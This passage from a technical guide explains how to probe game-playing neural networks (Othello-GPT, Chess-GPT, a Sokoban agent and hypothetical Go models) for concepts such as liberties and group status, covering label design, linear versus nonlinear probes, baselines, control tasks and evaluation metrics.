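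Those were endgame puzzles, so the figures cannot be applied to life and death. They do show that more search doesn't reliably turn an engine's estimate into an exact label. Researchers can measure how often the labels are wrong by comparing them with a solver's on a sample of positions. If 10% are wrong, a probe that recovers the true status perfectly will score only about 90%.

### Fighting liberties and failed probes

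The liberty labels have no such errors, but they may measure the wrong quantity. David Wu, KataGo's developer, argues that strong play depends less on the literal count than on "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a chain. Suppose a chain has two liberties, one of which is an eye, and an attacking stone played on the other could be captured unless the attacker first makes a connecting move. Capturing the chain then takes three moves, so it has three fighting liberties.

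The number of fighting liberties can vary with the purpose. A chain might have four in a race against one opposing group and six against another, because some of the extra moves help in only one of the races. A ko can make any whole number misleading. Wu therefore expects networks to have learned a collection of rules of thumb that usually work, and recommends studying eyes before liberties, because eyes are more clear-cut and a player rarely needs to count beyond two.

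The chain in position 1 has fewer literal liberties than the chain in position 2, but its fighting liberties are unlimited because White can never capture it. A network that represented only the difficulty of capture would rank the two chains in the opposite order from the literal labels.

A liberty probe can therefore fail on a model that has learned something more useful than the literal count. But this explanation is too convenient to accept without a test, especially since fighting liberties have no agreed definition. One workable definition would be the number of times a chain's owner can play elsewhere before the attacker captures the chain, assuming the attacker tries to minimize that number. A search could compute this for small local positions, and the researcher could train a second probe on the new labels.

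If the model represents fighting liberties, the second probe should succeed, and the literal probe's errors should cluster where the two counts disagree. Both probes should do well on chains that have no eyes and whose liberties the attacker can fill directly, because the two counts match there. If the literal probe fails on those chains as well, fighting liberties cannot explain the failure. The model may not track liberties, or it may represent them at another symbol or layer, or in a form that the probe cannot read.

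## Fitting linear and nonlinear probes

Once every position is labelled, the researcher chooses a probe and fits it to the saved activations. The result can depend heavily on how the labels describe the board. At first, only a nonlinear probe seemed able to read Othello-GPT's board, but a linear probe works just as well if it predicts whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white.

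### The two formulas

A probe takes one activation vector *x* of *d* numbers, read at one symbol in one layer. A linear probe that chooses among *K* classes computes

*p* = softmax(*Wx* + *b*)

where *W* is a table of *K* × *d* weights and *b* is a list of *K* constants. The sum *Wx* + *b* gives each class a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The researcher fits *W* and *b* by lowering −log *p* for the correct class, the same kind of loss that trains the model.

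A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer of *H* units:

*p* = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x* + *b*₂) + *b*₁)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, the two tables of weights would be equivalent to one, and the probe would be linear. Li and colleagues used this form for Othello-GPT but left out the constants.

Suppose a Go model has vectors of 512 numbers, and the labels put chains into four classes: one, two, three, and four or more liberties. Leaving out the constants, the probes have these sizes:

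| Probe | One probe shared by all points | A separate probe for each of 361 points |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 512 × 4 = 2,048 weights | 739,328 weights |
| Nonlinear, 256 hidden units | 512 × 256 + 256 × 4 = 132,096 weights | 47,686,656 weights |

Empty points have no liberty count, so the researcher can skip them or give them a fifth class. The extra class raises the score, though, because empty points are easy to recognize.

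### How new labels made Othello-GPT's board linear

Li and colleagues fitted probes that classified each tile as black, white or empty. At the seventh layer, the nonlinear probes misclassified 26.2% of tiles in an untrained network and 1.7% in the trained one. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%. Error rates varied by less than 0.1 percentage points over 100 repetitions, so chance in the fitting cannot explain the gap. They concluded that the model seemed to represent the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

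In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model but labelled each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. Their best linear probe was right on 99.6% of tiles. With the old labels, the best linear probe was right on 75.0% and the best nonlinear probe on 98.7%. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same pattern in an eight-layer model they trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of tiles misjudged at each layer.

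| Layer | Linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | Nonlinear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | Linear, mine/yours (Hazineh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *s* be +1 when Black is to play and −1 when White is. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opposing disc. Suppose the model stores both numbers so that a weighted sum of its activations can recover either one. The disc's colour is the product *m* × *s*, which is +1 (black) when the two numbers are equal and −1 (white) when they differ.

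No weighted sum of *m* and *s* can separate black discs from white ones. Suppose *am* + *bs* + *k* were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two black cases give *a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0, which add up to 2*k* > 0. The two white cases similarly add up to 2*k* < 0, a contradiction. A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units, because ReLU(*m* + *s*) + ReLU(−*m* − *s*) is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The nonlinear probes on Othello-GPT may well have been doing this calculation.

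Hazineh and colleagues point out that "mine" and "yours" are the natural categories for this model. It predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer) attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's.

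The linear black/white probes still classified about three in four tiles correctly. Empty tiles are easy to identify, and Garg found that a record of where each player placed discs, ignoring flips, explains the rest of that score.

### Whose stone it is in Go

A linear probe for liberties can fail if its labels ignore who owns the chain. Although a chain's liberty count doesn't depend on whose turn it is, a player wants to capture an opposing chain in atari and rescue their own, so a model that predicts moves may represent the two cases as opposites. Suppose it stores +1 for the player's own chain in atari, −1 for an opposing one and 0 for any other chain. A linear probe could tell the three apart, but it could not learn the plain label "in atari", because no weighted sum is high at both +1 and −1 and low at 0. Labels that combine the owner with the liberty count avoid this problem, and with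 four liberty classes there are eight of them.

Group status needs the same treatment, because "unsettled" covers both a friendly group that the player to move can save and an opposing group that they can kill.

Another way to avoid the problem is to fit one set of probes to positions with Black to play and another to positions with White to play. Within each group of positions *s* is constant, so colour and ownership are the same labels under different names, and a linear probe can recover either. Karvonen (2024) did this in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* for Chess-GPT, a model that reads the moves of a chess game character by character. For each square, a probe with a 512 × 13 weight matrix classified the square as empty or as holding one of the six kinds of piece on either side. The best probes were right on 99.6% of squares in a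 16-layer model, compared with 74.7% in an untrained one.

According to Karvonen, the linear method had worked poorly on the Othello model trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the model had seen too few games, and the chess result fits that explanation, since Chess-GPT learned from 16 million human games. But Karvonen fitted separate probes for White and Black, so the result does not show that Chess-GPT represents "my knight" the same way for both sides.

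For some models and datasets, labelling stones by colour ("black" or "white") is no different from labelling them by ownership ("mine" or "theirs"). The network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) always receives the board from the point of view of the player to move. If every problem in a Go collection has Black to play, "black" and "mine" also mean the same thing, and no probe can show which the model uses. If some problems have Black to play and others White, a model that reads a serialized board receives each stone's colour directly, so it could represent both colour and ownership. Both sets of labels are then worth trying.

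### One probe per point or one for all

Probes that read the model's activations at the last symbol need separate weights for each point on the board. When each point is read at its own symbol, researchers can either train a separate probe for each point or use one probe for the whole board.

Separate probes for each point allow for differences in how the model represents liberties across the board, but they need far more data. Suppose that stones occupy a given point in half of 10,000 positions, and that 5% of those stones are in atari. The probe for that point gets 250 examples of atari to fit 512 weights for the class. A shared probe gets about 90,000 such examples, although many are near-duplicates because all the stones in a chain have the same label. It also tests the stronger claim that the model uses one code for liberties everywhere.

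*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides a good template for shared probes. The paper studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network is a recurrent convolutional network, not a transformer, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of an 8×8 grid. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto a square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had five classes, the four directions and "never", so it needed only 32 × 5 = 160 weights.

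Bush and colleagues then gave the probes the 3×3 patch of activations around each square, which took 1,440 weights, but the scores hardly improved. The larger patch helped a lot when the probes were given the raw puzzle instead, but they still did far worse than the probes given activations. This is good evidence that the network gathers the relevant information at the square itself.

The same comparison would work for Go in a model without a causal mask. In position 2, the raw 3×3 patch around A2 includes the liberties at A1 and B1 but not the one at C1. If a probe can count all three from A2's vector alone across many such positions, attention must have brought information about C1 into that vector, though the probe could still be doing the counting itself.

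A probe that reads at the last symbol can also use fewer weights by sharing some of them across board points. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) gives each Othello tile a short vector *r* and each class a short vector *f*. A transformation *M*, shared by all tiles, maps the activations *x* to a small matrix, and the score for a tile and class is *r*ᵀ*M*(*x*)*f*. With 52 numbers per tile and two per class, this probe has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for 64 separate linear probes. Both reach about 99% accuracy. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.2% and 99.4% for the two designs at the fifth layer. With vectors of the same length, the Go example would need 72,028 weights instead of 739,328, though a board with 361 points may need longer vectors.

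Sometimes an individual point is the wrong unit to probe. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) probed a transformer trained on the steps of Sudoku solutions. Linear probes for the digit in each cell reached only 80% accuracy, but probes for the digits already in each row, column or box and for the digits that could still go in each cell reached 100%. Sudoku's rules depend on these facts. Go's capture rule applies to whole chains, so a model might store a liberty count at just one of a chain's stones. A probe shared across points would then fail at the other stones, while a probe applied to the average of the chain's activations might succeed.

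### Liberties as classes or as a number

A liberty probe can also predict the count as a single number, *w*·*x* + *b*. This takes only 513 parameters and uses the order of the counts, so mistaking one liberty for two is penalized less than mistaking one for six. But it assumes that the model spaces the counts evenly along a line, which it may not do, since low counts matter most in play. A probe that treats each count as a separate class does not need this assumption.

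A linear probe can fit well even when the model doesn't store the quantity along a straight line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text, which it needs to predict line breaks. A linear probe for the count explained 98.5% of the variance, but the model stored the counts along a curve that twists through six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single dimension would not keep different counts distinct enough, while a separate dimension for each count would be wasteful.

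They also fitted 150 class probes, one for each count, which had a typical error of five characters. That error is fairly small for a line of up to 150 characters, but far too large for liberties. Classes are therefore the better starting point for Go, though adding a numerical probe is useful for chains with many liberties.

### Layers and training positions

Othello-GPT's board state becomes easier to read through the first six layers. In Chess-GPT, the best layer for reading the board was the sixth of eight in the smaller model and the twelfth of 16 in the larger one. Karvonen also probed Chess-GPT for players' skill, which was easiest to read at the last layer. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that linear probes usually do best in the middle layers and that nobody has fully explained why. They argue that a claim about linear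 representation has a definite meaning only when the model, layer, feature and set of inputs are stated.

The safest approach is to fit probes at every layer and report all the scores. If the researcher wants to use only the best layer, they should pick it on a separate set of positions, because choosing the highest of eight test scores makes the result look better than it is.

Published probes have used different amounts of data. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games, but their probes stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples. Karvonen used 10,000 games, and Kniazev and Fijalkow used 5,120 puzzles. For Go, the number of examples in the rarest class matters more than the total number of positions. To check whether there are enough examples, a researcher can double the training set and see whether the score on new positions still rises.

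Nonlinear probes need more examples than linear ones and can do worse when they have too few. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes for bias in language models on small samples. The linear probe made 69 of 72 possible detections, while two nonlinear probes made 46 and 53. So we would learn little about the model if a nonlinear probe failed on a few hundred life-and-death problems.

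All positions from one game or life-and-death problem should go into the same set, either training or test. Consecutive positions often differ by a single stone, so a flexible probe could otherwise score well by memorizing near-copies. Li and colleagues describe a random 80/20 split of individual examples, which does not rule this out. Such memorization is unlikely to explain their main result, because the probes on the untrained network had the same advantage and still misclassified about a quarter of the tiles.

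### Scores for unequal classes

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, can be very misleading when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 chains in a test set are in atari. A probe that always predicts "not in atari" is 95% accurate, although it finds none of those 50 chains. A probe that finds most of them but raises some false alarms can have lower accuracy.

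| | Always "not in atari" | Useful probe |
|---|---|---|
| Atari chains found | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 0 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Plain accuracy | 95% | 89.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| F1 score for atari | 0 | 0.43 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for each class, which are 80% and 90% for the useful probe. The F1 score is 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of atari chains found, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number missed. F1 is low here because 95 of the 135 alarms are false, which balanced accuracy does not show. F1 also depends on how common atari is, so scores from collections with different shares of atari are not directly comparable.

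Karvonen's chess results show the same problem. The untrained networks reached about 75% accuracy, but their F1 scores were about 0.82 for blank squares and only 0.47 to 0.68 for pieces, depending on the type. The trained networks scored at least 0.97 for every piece. Bush and colleagues used the average F1 over all classes because the right answer for most Sokoban squares was "never".

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen chain in atari a higher score than a randomly chosen chain that isn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Since AUC does not depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no", it can show that a probe still ranks chains correctly when its cut-off no longer suits the data. Kniazev and Fijalkow fitted probes at the start of Sudoku puzzles and applied them unchanged to later stages.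 The share of fully correct answers fell towards zero as the grid filled up, but AUC stayed at 1.0. A liberty probe fitted to openings and tested on crowded endgames could fail in the same way.

For numerical labels, the usual measure is explained variance, *R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)², where *y* is the true value, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average of the true values. It compares the probe with one that always predicts the average. An average error alone lacks this comparison and can make a probe look better than it is. Karvonen first predicted White's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, with an average error of 150 points, but most players were between 1550 and 1900, and a probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215.

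Karvonen then switched to classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050. The probe on the 16-layer model got 90.5% right, compared with 69.3% for the untrained network. This gave a clearer contrast but left out everyone in between. Testing a liberty probe only on chains with one or six liberties would have the same weakness, because it would leave out the hardest distinctions.

An average over all positions can also hide where a probe fails. When Li and colleagues sorted tiles by how long they had been in their current state, moderately sized nonlinear probes did worst on tiles that had changed very recently or very long ago. A similar breakdown for a Go model that reads move lists could show whether probe errors cluster just after a capture.

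### When the linear and nonlinear probes disagree

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), if only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the model may represent the concept in a complicated form, or the probe may compute it from other information. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues for nonlinear probes because they can reveal things a linear probe misses, but warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can succeed by doing the computation itself.

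Before accepting either explanation, the researcher should try other labels, such as own and opposing chains, since a similar relabelling was enough to let a linear probe read Othello-GPT's board. The researcher should then fit the same nonlinear probe to an untrained network and to the raw board. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes a measure, proposed by Voita and Titov in 2020, that accounts for a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy. It would favour the smaller of two equally accurate probes.

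If both probes succeed, the linear result is the stronger evidence, and it identifies a direction along which the researcher can later change the activations to test whether the model uses it. But a linear probe can still do some counting. A lone stone's liberties are its empty neighbours, so a linear probe could count them with a weighted sum over a bare copy of the board. Chains that bend around a liberty are a better test, because such a sum counts the shared liberty more than once.

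If neither probe succeeds, the model may not represent the concept, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong label, layer or unit. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with their first probes and later realized they had been looking for quantities the model did not represent cleanly. The researcher can test the same procedure on something the model almost certainly represents, such as which points are empty. If that fails too, the problem is probably in the method.

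Another option is to compare models without labels. Yuan and Søgaard object that probes can exploit accidental correlations and do not show how a model arranges information as a whole. They instead learned a linear map from one Othello model's final-layer activations to another's, and found that the mapped activations were very similar to the second model's. In some cases the models matched with up to 99% accuracy, even without paired training examples. This is good evidence that different models learn a similar structure, but it does not identify what they share. Two Go models could match closely because both had learned the same shortcut, and we would still need a probe to find out whether either one represents liberties.

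## Baselines a probe score must beat

A liberty probe that is right 90% of the time would be impressive if guessing were right 40% of the time, but much less so if a few facts about each stone's surroundings were enough to reach 82%. Researchers therefore need to know how well simpler methods predict the same labels. Early work, from around 2018 to 2021, compared the probe with one fitted to an untrained network, to meaningless labels or to a simpler input. Work from 2026 keeps these comparisons but uses them to test for particular shortcuts, and adds an upper reference point to the lower one that these baselines provide.

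### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from a declared set of simple inputs, without the trained model. The ceiling is the best score reachable from everything in the model's input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalized score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

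A value of 0 means the probe does only as well as the simple inputs, and 1 means it does as well as the full input allows. The value is negative if the probe does worse than the simple inputs.

For a numerical label *T* and simple inputs *O*, the floor is 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*), the share of the label's variance that *O* explains. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of *O*. It cannot be lower than the floor, because the full input includes the simple inputs. A probe can exceed the ceiling only by luck in the test sample, because the model computes its activations from the full input. For class labels, Garg uses accuracy instead.

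Headroom, the gap between the baseline score and the best score the input allows, can vanish in two ways. First, the label may hardly depend on anything beyond the simple inputs given to the baseline. For example, the colours of the neighbouring and diagonal points completely determine whether a point is an eye under the traditional test, so a baseline given those colours leaves no headroom. Second, the input may lack information that the label depends on. For example, a single board doesn't show whether a ko recapture is legal, because that depends on the previous position. In both cases, we can't learn what the model computed from a probe score.

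Garg showed that raw probe scores can be misleading, using transformers trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. When the studies became noisier, the variance explained by one probe fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling, the most that could be recovered from the data, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The normalized score rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The model was recovering about the same share of the available information, so the lower raw score did not mean that its representation had deteriorated.

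### The Othello test

Garg applied the method to the original Othello-GPT with 1,000 games of random legal moves. Garg used eight positions from each game and all 64 tiles in each position, which gave 512,000 examples. All examples from the same game went into the same split. For each floor, Garg fitted a linear predictor, a small neural network and two predictors built from decision trees, then kept whichever did best on a separate set of games.

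Each of the three floors adds inputs to the one before. None of them computes which discs have flipped. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The table gives the share of the gap between each floor and the ceiling that each of three probes recovers.

| Simple inputs | Floor | Linear, black/white (0.74) | Nonlinear, black/white (0.89) | Linear, mine/theirs (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
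| Move number and the tile's location | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also whether and by whom one of the last four moves was on the tile, and its distance from the last move | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also whether any player has used the tile, who it was and how long ago | 0.80 (0.81 for mine/theirs) | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The lowest baseline agrees with an older one from Nanda and colleagues, who found that always predicting the most likely colour for each tile at each move, based on 60,000 games, was right 61.8% of the time.

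The strongest baseline predicts the board as it would be if discs never flipped. The linear black/white probe does worse than this, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. Empty tiles make up about 46% of the examples. If the probe got all of those right, it classified only 53% of the discs correctly, barely better than chance. The mine/theirs probe closes almost all of the gap between the same baseline and perfect accuracy, which is strong evidence that the activations reflect the flips.

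The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low. Garg fitted it to about 4,700 positions per tile, fewer than in the original study, and calls the scores lower bounds. The original nonlinear probe got about 98% of tiles right, which would be roughly nine-tenths of the way from the same baseline to perfect accuracy.

The results also depend on which simple inputs Garg allowed. A floor that used rules of thumb to predict flips would be higher, and every probe would recover less of the remaining headroom. Garg recommends declaring the floors before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several nested floors if no single one is the obvious choice.

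### Floors for liberties in Go

A similar series of baselines for liberties can start with location as the input and end with the whole board. The table shows how the inputs for the black stone on A2 differ between positions 1 and 2, where its chain has two and three liberties, respectively.

| Simple inputs | Stone on A2 in positions 1 and 2 | What beating the floor shows |
|---|---|---|
| The point's location | Identical | The probe does more than learn where chains tend to have many liberties |
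| Also the neighbouring points' colours | Identical: one empty, one white, one black | The activations reflect more than the stone's immediate neighbours |
| Also the repeated-count sum (the shortcut that counts shared liberties more than once) | 5 and 4 | The activations contain information about the count that the sum lacks |
| Also the raw board symbols | Different at B1 | The count is easier to read from the activations than from the board |

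Any predictor that has only the location and the neighbours' colours must give the same answer for A2 in both positions. But such a predictor would score very well on opening positions, where many chains are single stones whose liberties are just their empty neighbours. The baseline therefore has to be measured on the same positions as the probe. If a probe scored 0.95 on openings and 0.85 on crowded boards, it might still be closing more of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on the crowded boards.

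The repeated-count sum is a demanding floor because computing it already requires tracing the chain. A model could trace chains correctly and still fail to beat this floor because it counts shared liberties twice. If a probe beats the neighbour floor but not the repeated-count floor, the model may still carry out most of the steps needed to count liberties. To beat the repeated-count floor, the probe needs some information about which liberties are shared, although a rough measure of the chain's compactness might be enough.

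The raw-board floor should use the same type of probe as the activations, fitted to the same positions. A sufficiently powerful predictor could learn to count liberties from the board and score 1, leaving no headroom. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem using an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the plain text but is less useful because it still has to be decrypted. A Go network may similarly count liberties that are only implicit in the raw board, and we can measure that contribution only by limiting how much the probe can compute. For the other floors, it is safer to use the strongest predictor available.

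If the same probe is used for every point on the board, its raw input should be centred on the point being probed, so that "the point to the left" is always in the same place. On a 5×5 board this takes a 9×9 window with four states per cell (black, white, empty and off the board), or 324 inputs. A full-size board needs a 37×37 window and 5,476 inputs. That is over ten times as many as the 512 activations in our example, so the researcher needs enough training positions that adding more would improve neither the raw-input probe nor the activation probe.

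Group status needs its own baseline, built from simple inputs. These should include the number of liberties and eyes, the size of the enclosed space and the side to play, because a probe could predict many status labels from these alone.

### Ceilings and a worked example

The highest achievable probe score is 1 for liberties, because the board determines them exactly. It is also 1 for eyes once the researcher has fixed a definition. For status labels from a completed search, it is 1 if the model's input shows or implies the search's assumptions about ko, safe stones and whose turn it is.

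In an invented example, a liberty probe scores 0.90, guessing scores 0.40, and the best predictor from the simple inputs, the floor, scores 0.82. Relative to guessing, the probe seems to achieve (0.90 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 83% of the possible improvement. Relative to the floor, it achieves (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 44%. If the floor could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.84, that share ranges from 50% to 38%.

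The ceiling on a probe's score is uncertain when an engine makes the status labels. The engine may label the same position differently on a second search, or use the history of the game, which a single board leaves out. If the engine's mistakes follow a pattern, a probe could in principle predict them too, and the ceiling would be close to 1. But if the question is about true status, the engine's own accuracy, for example 0.95, is the more sensible upper limit.

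With that ceiling, the invented probe would recover 62% of the headroom instead of 44%. Setting the ceiling too low makes a probe look better than it is, so Garg sets unknown ceilings to 1, which can only reduce a positive score. For Go, a researcher could report two scores, one with a ceiling of 1 and one with a ceiling based on how often the engine agrees with an exact solver.

Normalized scores become unstable when the baseline leaves little room for improvement. Garg also examined probes that predict a user's education from the chatbot's activations. A baseline using only the wording of the conversations scored 0.97, so a probe that scored 0.93 had a normalized score of −1.17. Comparing the raw scores and their margins of error is better in such cases. A liberty probe on simple opening positions could easily have the same problem.

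*MetaOthello* (2026) scores a model's move predictions on a similar scale, which measures how much of the avoidable uncertainty the model has removed compared with random guessing. The scale accounts for the number of valid moves because a prediction loss that is the best possible when many moves are valid is poor when only one is.

### The same network, untrained

A probe can beat a raw-board baseline even if the network has learned nothing. A network with random weights combines its inputs in many nonlinear ways, some of which may help a linear probe. Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the network measures the score that the network's design and input produce without training, so that this score is not attributed to training.

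Probes can score high even on an untrained model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites probes that reached 0.89 for castling rights (whether a player may still make a special move with the king and rook) on the untrained version of a chess model. These rights tend to disappear as the game goes on, so the length and notation of the move list help to predict them. The number of stones on a Go board could similarly help to predict liberties, since chains tend to have fewer of them when the board is crowded.

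Beating an untrained network shows that the trained network learned something relevant, but what it learned may be much simpler than the labelled concept. Li and colleagues' linear black/white probes did somewhat better on the trained network than on the untrained one, yet Garg's floor suggests that they were reading only who had placed each disc. A Go model that had learned only the repeated-count sum would also beat its untrained copy.

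The untrained baseline needs as much care as the main probe, because a weak baseline makes any trained model look good. Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37% accuracy for linear probes on a randomly initialized Othello model, while Li and colleagues found more than 70%. A well-fitted probe should at least match the accuracy of always guessing "empty", which is above 37%, so the lower figures may reflect a fitting problem.

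A variant of this baseline randomizes only part of the trained model. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) kept the trained word vectors of ELMo, an early language model, and randomized all the layers above them. Probes that labelled grammatical phrases scored 75.9% on the word vectors alone, 77.6% on the first randomized layer and 86.4% on the same layer with its trained weights, so the randomized layer added little. In Go, the same procedure would separate what a model learns about individual symbols from what its later layers compute.

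A researcher can also compare probe scores from two stages of training. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) probes a language model for facts about a game board before and after reinforcement learning. The probe for whose turn it was had an AUC of 1.000 at both stages, so it had no room to improve. Probes for the strategic situation had room to improve, but the linear probe scored 0.686 before reinforcement learning and 0.684 after it. Comparing early and late versions of a Go model could show whether liberties become easier to read before or after its moves improve.

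Methods that look for features without labels show a sharper contrast with random networks. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation with a few active features, on chess and Othello models. They tried to reconstruct the board from features that reliably matched particular pieces on particular squares. The scores were 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello, compared with 0.01 and 0.08 for random networks. Part of this contrast arises because the scores exclude empty squares, which inflate ordinary probe scores. The method also missed some information that was present, since linear probes on the trained models reached 0.98 and 0.99.

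### Meaningless labels for Go patterns

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to measure how much of a task a probe can learn by itself, which an untrained network does not show. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They define "selectivity" as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

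| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but could memorize far more. Reducing it to ten hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on that task. Using fewer training examples or penalizing large weights could also raise selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not raise it consistently.

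For Go, the equivalent of a word could be the 3×3 pattern around a stone. Away from the edge, each of the eight surrounding points can be black, white or empty, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 patterns for each colour of stone. The researcher assigns each pattern a random liberty class, matching the class frequencies in the real labels, and uses that class wherever the pattern occurs. A program can do this by hashing each pattern and using the hash to choose its class.

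A control task must assign its random labels to patterns that recur, because a probe can't memorize a label for a pattern that wasn't in its training data. Whole boards wouldn't work, since almost all the test positions would be new. Giving each example its own random label fails for the same reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs, but without a repeating pattern no probe can beat chance on new examples, and selectivity is then just the score above chance. Shuffling all the labels, as *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* does, can show that a score is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't measure memorization on new examples.

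High selectivity shows that a probe did more than attach arbitrary labels to familiar patterns, but the probe may still be applying a simple rule without any help from the model's computation. For example, a linear probe that counted the empty points next to a stone would be highly selective, because it would do well on many liberty labels and badly on the random ones.

Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look less selective than the alternatives, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must be due to the probe alone. A model's activations may identify each word clearly, which makes the random tags easier to learn. A Go model's activations may likewise preserve the local pattern around each stone,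 even if the model also represents liberties.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) designs its meaningless labels around a specific shortcut. It probes the internal states a language model produces while reasoning step by step, to predict whether transferring a state will lead the model to solve the task without writing out the steps. Later states succeed less often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing how far along the reasoning a state comes from. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they were not relying on position alone.

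For liberties, the researcher could group chains by their repeated-count sum and shuffle the real labels within each group, keeping the same label for all stones in a chain. Shuffling preserves the relationship between the sum and the liberty count but removes every other link between the labels and the board, so the best possible control probe predicts the most common count for each sum. With enough data, the control probe's score should equal the floor for the sum alone. A higher score from the probe trained on real labels would show that it can distinguish chains with the same sum.

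*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had already combined such a control with a normalized score, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the control's error. For accuracy with a ceiling of 1, this is Garg's formula with the control task in place of the floor. Garg's main changes are to declare which simple inputs the floor may use and to estimate the ceiling instead of assuming perfect accuracy is possible.

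### How much data the probe needs

Two probes can reach similar accuracy even if one needed far more examples or a much more complicated rule. Voita and Titov measure this effort as description length, the number of bits needed to communicate all the labels to someone who already has the activations. Fewer bits are needed when there are strong regularities between the activations and the labels.

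Their simpler version, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. The sender and receiver fit identical probes to the labels sent so far and use them to encode the next block. If the probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, that label costs −log₂ *p* bits. For *n* labels in *K* classes and blocks that end at *t*₁, *t*₂, ..., *t*_S = *n*, the total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁)

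where *p*ᵢ comes from the probe fitted to the first *t*ᵢ labels, and the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *S* − 1. The table applies this to 1,000 chains in four liberty classes, with invented costs in bits.

| Block | Activations | Raw board |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels, without a probe | 200 | 200 |
| Next 400, with a probe fitted to 100 | 320 | 600 |
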